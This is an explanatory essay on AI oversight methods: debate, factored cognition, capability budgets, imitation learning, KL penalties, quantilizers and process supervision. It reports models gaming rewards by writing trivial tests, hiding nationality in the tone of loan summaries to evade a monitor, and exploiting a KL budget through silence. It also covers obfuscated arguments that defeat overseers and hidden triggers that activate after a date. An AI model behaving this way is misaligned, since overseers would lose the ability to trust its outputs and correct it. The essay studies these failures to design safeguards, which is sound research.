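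These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judgments after seeing the data. The judges disagreed so much that the choice of rule made a large difference. The best results came from rejecting a step whenever roughly the most sceptical judge rated it below 23%. When Ought instead required the middle judgment to exceed 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that stepwise judging can beat guessing, but it tested too few arguments to show that the method is reliable.

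Under a moderate rule, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its charged reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but none of them tied the excitement to the politics. The second expert could respond only with quotations, and no quotation from the review could show that this link was missing.

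In another review, Ebert called some activists "rich kids" and "brats". Judges who saw those words could easily think the activists were in high school, but he meant they were immature adults. The clues to their ages were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could contain only 200. True claims were hard to support for a similar reason, since a critic can make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any single sentence.

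In each of these cases, information in the whole text disappeared when someone split the text up. To fix this, Ought proposed larger trees with smaller steps and richer rebuttals, and it hoped that five-level trees could eventually settle claims about collections of books. But the experiment couldn't establish that two levels were better than one, or what would happen at ten. The experts were also Ought staff, who were instructed to choose claims that suited two-level arguments. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results on a forum, where a reader later asked what had become of the work and what that implied for factored cognition.

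### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Ought's experts sometimes argued for false claims, but no one rewarded them for fooling the judges. A developer who rewards an AI for arguments that pass inspection may teach it to write arguments that pass whether or not they are true. Process supervision, which rewards a model for steps judged sound, carries this risk too.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI to check the first. The two take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with computer code. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other says that one function gives the wrong result. They argue over a single step inside that function, then over how an outside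 library behaves. Finally, the person only has to check which version of the library is installed.

This works if the honest AI can find the bad step. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that when people debated physics questions under rules like these, dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. It calls these obfuscated arguments.

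A debater defending a false answer chooses a statement that sounds relevant, that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater then argues that the statement is true and that the false answer follows from it, and defends the statement in the same way. After many rounds, the argument contains plenty of substantial claims, some of them false, and neither the debater nor an honest opponent knows which ones. The opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

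Barnes and Christiano give an example involving RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. An honest debater can run a standard test that shows the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could keep narrowing the range until they had factored the number, and nobody is known to have done that. So the honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can reply that the proof behind the standard test must contain one too.

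Barnes and Christiano admit that a careful judge might see through this particular trick, because factoring is known to be hard. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones, which were also long. One honest argument had around 30 parts, with less than half of it written out, and a judge often had to be 99% sure of something to favour the honest side at the end.

Spot checks are unlikely to catch a single false step in a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, someone who checks 50 at random will miss it 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to search thoroughly, or if it is robust enough to hold despite several mistakes. They think many important decisions rest on neither kind of argument, and they had no solution. They also note that experts can be justifiably confident of far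 more than they could prove to a layperson in a manageable number of steps. An AI with concepts of its own might be in the same position with every human judge.

Limiting an AI to steps people can follow therefore doesn't guarantee true conclusions. The archive and deletion skills that together destroyed a firm's contracts had a flaw in how they combined, and a patient enough reviewer could find it by testing pairs of skills. In an obfuscated argument, the reviewer may not find the flaw even with a powerful AI helping to search.

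*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol in which one AI writes out its complete reasoning in human-sized steps, a second AI points to a step that is wrong, and a person checks only that step. One human judgment can then settle an argument of any length. But if the first AI relies on learned shortcuts, its complete reasoning may be too long to write out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a way to avoid writing the whole thing. An AI called Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and another called Bob gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she can't find a wrong estimate and tell which way it is wrong, Bob wins.

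This shifts the burden onto whoever made the complicated argument. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can undermine Alice's conclusion without knowing where the factors are, by giving each of her two claims an even chance of being true. She can't show that either estimate is unreasonable because she doesn't know where the factors are either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. Their proof constructs Bob by playing Alice against herself many times.

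The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by calling many of their steps doubtful. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a conclusion needs 300 independent statements to be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 74% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 5% likely. No human judge can reliably tell 99.9% from 99%, so it seems right to be suspicious of such an argument even when it is correct. Rejecting these arguments makes the method less useful, but an honest Bob still beats false arguments, whether or not they are stable.

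Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that an earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version includes their correction. The theorem is about idealised players who have learned the best strategies, so it doesn't establish that training would produce such players. But it suggests that a rule requiring followable steps would also have to exclude fragile arguments to protect a reviewer from false conclusions.

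### Setting a budget

Restricting each step does not restrict what the steps can achieve together, so a developer could also restrict how much the system stores and how fast it works. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed giving machines human limits like these. The phrase "artificial stupidity" originally referred to deliberate mistakes that make software more pleasant or convincing. For example, video game designers make enemies miss their first shot so that players learn where the attack is coming from without getting hurt. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to use the same idea to keep an AI no more capable than an average person. By 2020, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy) treated artificial stupidity as one of two competing approaches to long-term AI safety.

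They start with storage. The brain has perhaps 500 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and at one bit each it could hold no more than about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) bits. They would allow a machine far less. Following a remark Turing made in 1950, they suggest that ten million bits might be enough, and they call anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe. The text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes compressed, and they fear that a machine with all of it permanently in memory would be superintelligent in one respect.

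That limit is outdated. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes, so the limit would forbid it. A much smaller model would comply but could still consult Wikipedia online.

The proposal cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, give or take two. Its machine would have a stricter limit, with room for two or three pointers to things in long-term storage. People can get around their limit with paper. Turing's clerk sees only a few squares at a time but can still carry out any computation, because the rest is written on paper. A machine that can save notes to a file has the same advantage, so a small working memory would slow it down without limiting what it could eventually do.

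Trazzi and Yampolskiy also base their speed limits on psychology. People take up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, and they choose more slowly as the options grow in number and uncertainty, roughly in proportion to a mathematical measure of that uncertainty. An AI could be made to wait just as long. The two advise against simply slowing the processor to the pace of a brain, because a brain does far more at the same time. A machine that performed one operation at a time at the brain's rhythm of about ten cycles a second might not be able to think at all.

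They also list fourteen human biases that might make an AI safer. They argue that the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things will take, would stop it from successfully planning a takeover. The spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others are watching, would make it behave well even when unobserved. They warn that biases can cause irrational behaviour and need careful handling. The larger problem is that people with all fourteen biases have planned takeovers, and some succeeded. Several of the other biases also depend on the safety they are supposed to provide. For example, conservatism would preserve an AI's initial values, which helps only if those values were good.

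In the same paper, Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that completely specifying human limits is at least as hard as building human-level AI, which counts against their own project. To pass the Turing test, a machine must answer any question so much like a person that a judge can't tell the difference. Any problem that people can solve can be put as a question in the test, so passing it in general is as hard as building human-level AI. A complete specification of human limits would list which questions a person could answer in a given time and which answers they would be likely to give, so a machine could use it to pass the test.

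The argument applies only to a complete specification. A rule against a machine storing more than 10 gigabytes doesn't need one, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy go on to recommend several rough limits of that kind. The argument matters more for a cap that requires deciding, case by case, whether a person could have taken a given step. A developer might use a capable model to make those decisions, since models have become good at imitating people. But then the developer must build the powerful system before learning how to limit it.

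### What a brain's worth of computing buys

The simplest budget would let a machine perform as many operations per second as a human brain, but nobody knows how many that is. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote an upper estimate of 10¹⁷ from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith wrote a much longer study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* His estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

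The main range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so a regulator who set the limit at the top would allow ten thousand times as much computing as one who set it at the bottom. A language model that uses 200 billion operations per token would produce 50 tokens a second at the bottom and 500,000 at the top. People speak two or three words a second, so even at the strictest limit in this range, the model could write out its reasoning more than ten times as fast as a person talks.

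Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks and that nothing guarantees it uses its operations efficiently, so a better-designed machine could do more with fewer. They conclude that developers would have to specify the machine's structure as well as count its operations. That would return developers to the problem of describing how people think.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass people, and each exposes a different weakness in these budgets. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer.

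Limits on operations and reaction times restrict how fast each copy of an AI system works, but a company can obey them and still run as many copies as it likes. With 100,000 copies working at human pace, it would get 100,000 years of work every year. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a single high-end AI chip from 2022 provides roughly as much computing as a brain, and large data centres contain more than 100,000 such chips. Unlike a human workforce, the copies could all begin with the same training, and if one learned something useful, the company could copy what it learned to the rest overnight. HCH is a collective of this type, so knowing that Hugh is limited to a day's thought doesn't tell us much about what the tree could do.

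A limit on total work would count the work of every copy, and some proposed laws would restrict computing power in roughly this way. The limit is difficult to choose, though. If it allows only one person's work, the system might offer the developer little advantage over hiring someone, but if it allows ten thousand people's work, the copies may form a collective superintelligence, depending on how well they cooperate. Human organisations offer a little guidance, since most large ones are less capable than their members' combined abilities would suggest, but AI copies could share information much faster than people can.

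The budget could instead be the time a person would need to check the work. This fits the idea of followable steps better than a count of operations does. It would limit the length of obfuscated arguments and stop a developer from giving a reviewer a thousand files and calling them readable. It would also count the checking time for all the copies together. But it wouldn't limit the quality of the work, because work that is quick to check can be extremely hard to find. The announcement of the Jacobian counterexample, which settled an 87-year-old question, was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web.

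### Five pages that anyone in the field can follow

An example from December 2026 is even better because the AI produced an argument, not just a formula for people to test. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that move every point of a space while respecting addition and scaling. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator similarly keeps the points of some smaller part of the space within that part. In complex spaces with finitely many dimensions, the answer is yes. The open question was whether the same holds in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space most like ordinary geometry, for operators that never stretch anything by more than a fixed factor.

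Specialists had worked on it for decades. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts, Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for one important class of operators, and Victor Lomonosov extended this to a much larger class in 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer is no in some more general spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that it is yes in Hilbert space, but withdrew it after a gap emerged within days. In 2023 Enflo also announced a proof that the answer is yes.

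The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator with no such part. An internal research model had found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and helped improve the writing. The proof builds the operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, which extend operators on larger and larger finite spaces. It then supposes that some smaller part stays in place and derives a contradiction.

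Claude adapted its construction from one in an October OpenAI result on an easier version of the question, which it had read on 5 November while working on the problem. The OpenAI construction keeps its building blocks apart, whereas Claude joined copies of the same block with tiny adjustments. A mathematician can recognise this as an ordinary way to make progress, by taking someone else's idea and changing the part that doesn't work.

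The argument is available in two versions, with steps of very different sizes. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, mentions a written walkthrough by the mathematician Cătălin Badea that takes readers through the construction step by step. Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the ones before. That version runs to 3,753 lines and draws on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items, mostly from a shared library. Go Check Yourself rebuilt it and ran it through three separate checking programs, and all three accepted it. The Lean version is close to the work of Turing's clerk, because each step is small enough to check without mathematical insight, but there are so many steps that no person would want to check them all.

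The proof is short enough for specialists to read in full, and a computer has checked every step, so obfuscation is not a worry here. The proof would satisfy a cap that allows only followable steps, a strict limit on checking time, and a ban on arguments too long to search. Yet it answered a question that the best people in the field had failed to answer, several of whom had been trying to prove the opposite.

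As with the Jacobian counterexample, the finished result doesn't show whether the search for it, which took at least nine days, would also have complied with the cap. But a search using only steps that a person can follow could have reached the same result. To rule out such results, a developer would have to limit what the system achieves or which questions it may work on.

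## Training models to stay close to human behaviour

Developers can also try to keep a system humanlike without describing human thinking or counting steps. They can train a model to copy recorded human behaviour, or train it to be useful while penalising it for straying from what people do or would approve of. These methods rely on examples and judgments from people, which are much easier to get than a theory of the mind.

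### Predicting the next human move

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce recorded human behaviour. The first stage of training a language model is imitation learning on a huge scale, but it is hard to measure how closely the model resembles the people who wrote its training text. Chess is easier to study because websites record millions of games along with each player's skill rating.

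McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built nine models called Maia from games on Lichess, a chess site where the mean rating was 1525. Each model trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The model was given a position and the last six moves by each side, and learned to predict the move the player made, even if it was a bad one.

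The usual way to make a chess program beatable is to limit how far ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this also makes it play more like a human, using Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time. Its weakened versions chose the same move as a human player 33% to 41% of the time. The strongest version they tested best predicted the moves of players at nearly every level, including the weak ones. So a handicapped engine can stay under a capability ceiling without playing like a weak person.

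The Maias matched between 46% and 53% of moves, and each did best on players close to the level it had learned from. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. Accuracy has since improved steadily but modestly. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, on a test where the original Maia gets 51.6% and its successor Maia-2 gets 52.0%. Accuracy is unlikely to approach 100%, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves, and one player may choose differently on another day.

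Maia predicts people's moves better when it doesn't look ahead. Letting it explore even ten continuations lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Yet people do look ahead, and the masters in Gobet's study looked five half-moves ahead on average. Maia therefore reproduces human choices without looking ahead, at least explicitly, as people do. Training of this kind can make a model's moves humanlike, but it doesn't enforce the rule that a machine must use the same method as a person.

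### Imitators that beat the people they copy

Training a model to imitate people does not necessarily cap its ability at theirs, even though a perfect copy of a mediocre player would be mediocre. Each Maia chess model plays better than the people it learned from. Anderson and colleagues compare playing the 1100 model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

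Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect directly in *Transcendence*. They trained models on the written moves of Lichess games, without showing them the board or telling them the rules, and left out all players above a chosen rating. They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Close to 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained only on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained only on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

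Suppose a hundred players face the same position. Forty find the winning move, and the other sixty split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 finds the winning move 40% of the time, like the group. At a temperature near 0 it in effect takes a vote, and it finds the move every time because no single mistake is as popular. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator of equally weighted players can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, since it only matches their average performance. At a low enough temperature it will beat the best player, provided the moves that win these votes are better on average than that player's own choices.

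The vote goes wrong when many people make the same mistake. If 45 of the hundred players fall into one trap and 40 find the winning move, the low-temperature model plays the losing move every time. This may be why a third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. In the games they analysed, a low temperature improved the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but the gains were much larger in a few positions, and avoiding an occasional blunder can add hundreds of rating points.

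Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe voting as one of three ways a model can surpass the people in its training data. To test it outside chess, they invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote about it, each with random errors. When every expert had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' right answers matched while their errors were scattered.

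Selection is another route by which a model trained to imitate people can exceed what any one of them can do. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes on a subject will tend to imitate someone who knows it. It can then discuss both law and cryptography as well as a specialist in each, which few people can. The remaining route is generalisation, in which the model combines facts that no single person knew together. One expert might know who a woman's employer is and another where that employer has its headquarters, and a model that learned both facts could work out which city her employer is based in.

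Imitation therefore doesn't limit a model to the ability of any individual, but it may still keep the model close to steps that people can perform. In the chess example, the winning move came from forty ordinary players, and Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised. Generalisation is less reassuring, because a long enough chain of known facts can lead to a conclusion nobody has reached before, as proponents of factored cognition also hope to show. A developer who also wants to limit the model to the ability of an individual could run it at a temperature of 1 and accept human rates of error, but anyone with access to the temperature setting could remove that limit by changing it.

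### A strong player set to play badly

Maia-2 replaced the nine models with a single one that takes the player's rating as an input, so the same model now imitates both beginners and experts. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the model's expert knowledge when someone sets the rating low.

Researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when imitating low-rated players but found the best move when imitating high-rated ones. They then trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal numbers. The probes, which are simple classifiers, were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. Maia-2 therefore represents a threat internally even when it imitates a beginner who overlooks it.

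Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns those internal numbers into a move and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves on positions held back from this training rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. They had selected positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high setting, and they trained a separate final layer for each concept, so the result doesn't measure general playing strength. But it does show that the model still contained much of what a strong move requires, and that a small adjustment was enough to use it.

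This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a language model safe by having it imitate an average person. Someone who stole the model, or a developer under commercial pressure, might recover its expert abilities with little effort. Training only on data from average people would leave less expertise to recover, although the *Transcendence* models suggest that it would leave some.

### Charging a model for leaving the reference

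A pure imitator is often not useful enough to sell, so developers add reinforcement learning. To stop the model from changing beyond recognition, they can charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually the imitator it started as. This charge is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training looks for the model that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

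The divergence compares how likely the two models are to produce each output. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the outputs that the new model produces. It is zero if the models behave identically, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The number β sets the penalty per nat.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this objective has a simple ideal solution. The ideal model's probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This is a Bayesian update in which the reference model serves as the prior belief about what to write and the reward serves as evidence.

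If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an output with a reward of 1, relative to one with a reward of 0, by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose the reference model gives a bizarre answer once in 22,000 tries, and a flawed reward function assigns that answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The ideal new model gives the bizarre answer about half the time. The penalty is attractive for safety because an answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

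Researchers mostly use the penalty for another purpose. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the divergence as a proxy for how much of the original model's general ability survives, and notes that people usually measure progress by how much reward a method gains for a fixed divergence. It calculates the highest possible gain so that developers can see how far their methods fall short. Closing that gap is an improvement when the reward is sound, but a more efficient method can also exploit a flawed reward more thoroughly at the same divergence.

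### Why staying close to an imitator is not staying close to people

The reference model only approximates human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gap can make the penalty ineffective.

If a group of shop assistants would never insult a customer, a finite number of their conversations can't prove it, so an imitator trained on those conversations might give insults a probability of one in a thousand. A new model that matches the imitator, and so insults one customer in a thousand, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the assistants, because they would never do it.

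A rare insult may not matter much, but Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a more serious problem with an idealised imitator, one that gives some weight to every pattern a computer program could produce and more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that an assistant is always polite. Another is that it is polite until some unprecedented event, such as the calendar reaching 2040, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Every conversation before 2040 fits both hypotheses equally well. The imitator gives the first more weight because it is simpler, but it can't rule out the second.

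Each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first. After the event, a model trained by reinforcement learning can act as though the second hypothesis were true, for a penalty of about 14 nats. It incurs this penalty only once, because the imitator then assigns high probability to the strange behaviour continuing, so the model can continue it with almost no further penalty.

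More data helps little. Some simple events that had never happened will occur in the added data, but others always remain, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event rises extremely slowly as data grows. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and also served as the reference model. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. They found a penalty per nat hard to tune, so they limited the teacher to a total of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead.

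The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to draw empty replies from the student. The scoring program gave an empty message a neutral score of 0.5. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget early to establish the silence and needed very little more to maintain it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the 256 tokens available. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget trying to establish the silence but did not quite succeed. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated Mixtral's untrained teacher above the 10-nat teacher about 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher about 89% of the time.

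With a budget of 10 nats, a model can always do something its reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, and conclude that the agent had moved further from people than from Mixtral. Their judgement is a guess about the text Mixtral learned from, where blank turns might be more common than they suppose because of formatting errors. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm the part of the theory that links high reward to simplicity. It does show that a small total budget allows a large and lasting change in behaviour.

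A developer who checks only the average divergence per token could miss this. When the conversation got longer and the total budget stayed the same, the average fell, but silence took up at least as large a share of the teacher's replies.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It would keep a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and assign each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the assistant would never insult a customer under even one plausible hypothesis, an insult gets zero probability and therefore an infinite penalty. The probabilities would usually add up to less than one, and the system would ask a person for help with the remainder. In theory, with high probability, a model close to this imitator is at least as close to the actual person, and requests for help become rarer over time. Nobody knows how to build a practical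 version, and the caution that rules out radically inhuman behaviour may also rule out some very good ideas.

### Choosing at random from the best human plans

The KL penalty limits a model's average departure from human behaviour, so the model can still depart drastically in one case if it stays close in the rest. A quantilizer limits each action separately. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes her example of a system that tries to win as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

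A quantilizer takes a baseline distribution of actions (such as the trading plans people write), a score (such as expected profit) and a fraction *q*. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to how common each plan was in the baseline. If *q* is 1, it imitates people. As *q* approaches 0, it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring plan in the distribution.

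P(*x*) is the baseline probability of a plan, and Q(*x*) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Plans below the cut have Q(*x*) = 0. Plans above it keep their relative proportions, but their probabilities added up to only *q* in the baseline and must now add up to one, so each has Q(*x*) = P(*x*)/*q*. When several plans tie at the cut, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives each a share of the remaining probability, which is never more than P(*x*)/*q*. So for every plan, Q(*x*) ≤ P(*x*)/*q*.

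Now let *c*(*x*) be the hidden cost of a plan, which may be anything as long as it is never negative. Multiply both sides of the inequality by *c*(*x*) and add up over all plans:

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(*x*)*c*(*x*) ≤ Σ P(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*q* = (expected cost under P)/*q*.

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the human baseline. If *q* is 0.01 and the baseline cost is 0.001, the bound is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

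Suppose, for example, that a market crash counts as a harm of 1 and any other outcome as 0, and that ten of every 10,000 human trading plans would cause a crash. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans that score best. In the worst case, crashing the market is profitable, so all ten dangerous plans are among those 100 and the chance of a crash is one in ten. A system that always took the most profitable plan might cause a crash every time. The quantilizer limits the risk even if the developer doesn't know which plans are dangerous, or that market crashes are the problem.

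A one-in-ten chance of disaster is still terrible, and the bound gets worse quickly when a system chooses each step separately. If it quantilizes two successive steps at *q* = 0.01, a sequence of steps can become 10,000 times as likely as it was among people. With a human probability of disaster of 0.001, the bound rises to 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee is useful only if the system chooses a whole plan at once, or if the human baseline is extremely safe.

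A quantilizer is stricter than a KL budget that allows the same average divergence from human behaviour. With *q* at 0.01, a quantilizer diverges from its baseline by about 4.6 nats and cannot make any plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under the baseline. A model with a KL budget of 4.6 nats could take a plan that people choose once in 40,000 times and choose it half the time, making it 20,000 times as likely.

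The same inequality also limits a quantilizer's chance of success. If a person has one chance in a million of writing down a solution to some open problem, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 has at most one in 10,000. It is one of the few designs with a built-in capability ceiling defined relative to people. But the ceiling and the safety both depend on *q*, so a developer can't raise one without lowering the other. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limited optimisation of this kind because it restricts all of an agent's planning, harmless or not, and so reduces performance too much to be worthwhile as a safeguard.

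*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, then asks where a trusted distribution would come from. In practice it would have to come from an imitator, since nobody has millions of human plans for each new task. The bound then depends on the expected harm from the imitator's plans. If people never do something disastrous but a cautious imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the quantilizer may do it one time in ten. Quantilizing also doesn't specify how the system scores the plans. Each plan might be one that a person could have written, even if no person could do the calculation that ranked it.

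### Grading each line of the working

Process supervision rewards sound steps, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Under outcome supervision, a student who makes two errors that cancel out gets full marks. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains that step-by-step rewards can identify where the reasoning went wrong even if the answer is right.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early comparison of two ways to train a verifier, a model that rates another model's solutions. It used competition-style mathematics problems. One verifier learned to predict people's judgments of each line of a solution. Another learned only from whether the final answers were correct. Developers can have a model write many solutions to a problem and keep the one that the verifier rates highest.

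To compare the methods fairly, Lightman and colleagues replaced the human graders with a large verifier in smaller experiments. They trained new verifiers on identical solutions, varying only whether the feedback covered each step or the whole solution. Step-by-step feedback produced significantly better results whether they used one solution per problem or 200. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the main gain at about 8% and notes that collecting the human judgments took a lot of labour.

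This result was encouraging in 2023 because it suggested that the more readable method could also be the more accurate one. But the graders were checking school and competition mathematics, where a competent person can tell whether a line follows, and the gain came from better information about which steps were wrong. The result is little evidence of what would happen when a model proposes steps that its graders don't understand, or when a series of acceptable steps adds up to something unacceptable.

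### Approval that looks ahead

A model trained on rewards for each step can still learn to use one step to set up another. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over a whole task, so an early step gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. This can encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the credit for later rewards.

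MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, ordinary training favours the action with the highest

reward now + expected rewards later.

MONA favours the action with the highest

reward now + the overseer's approval.

Approval is the overseer's judgment of how useful an action will be later, made before seeing what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer. Training gives the agent no credit for a first move that would help ten steps later for reasons the overseer can't see.

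Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial tasks. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem, then write code that passed them. One reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and the other on the share of tests that the code passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to earn the second reward. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it never saw. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better code. The pattern held over ten runs of each method. However, the prompt had told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

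In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it 100% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her finances favourably when the application said she was Welsh, but included a warning about "very little disposable income" when it said she was English and nothing else changed. The later step used that tone to reject her.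 The model trained with MONA scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

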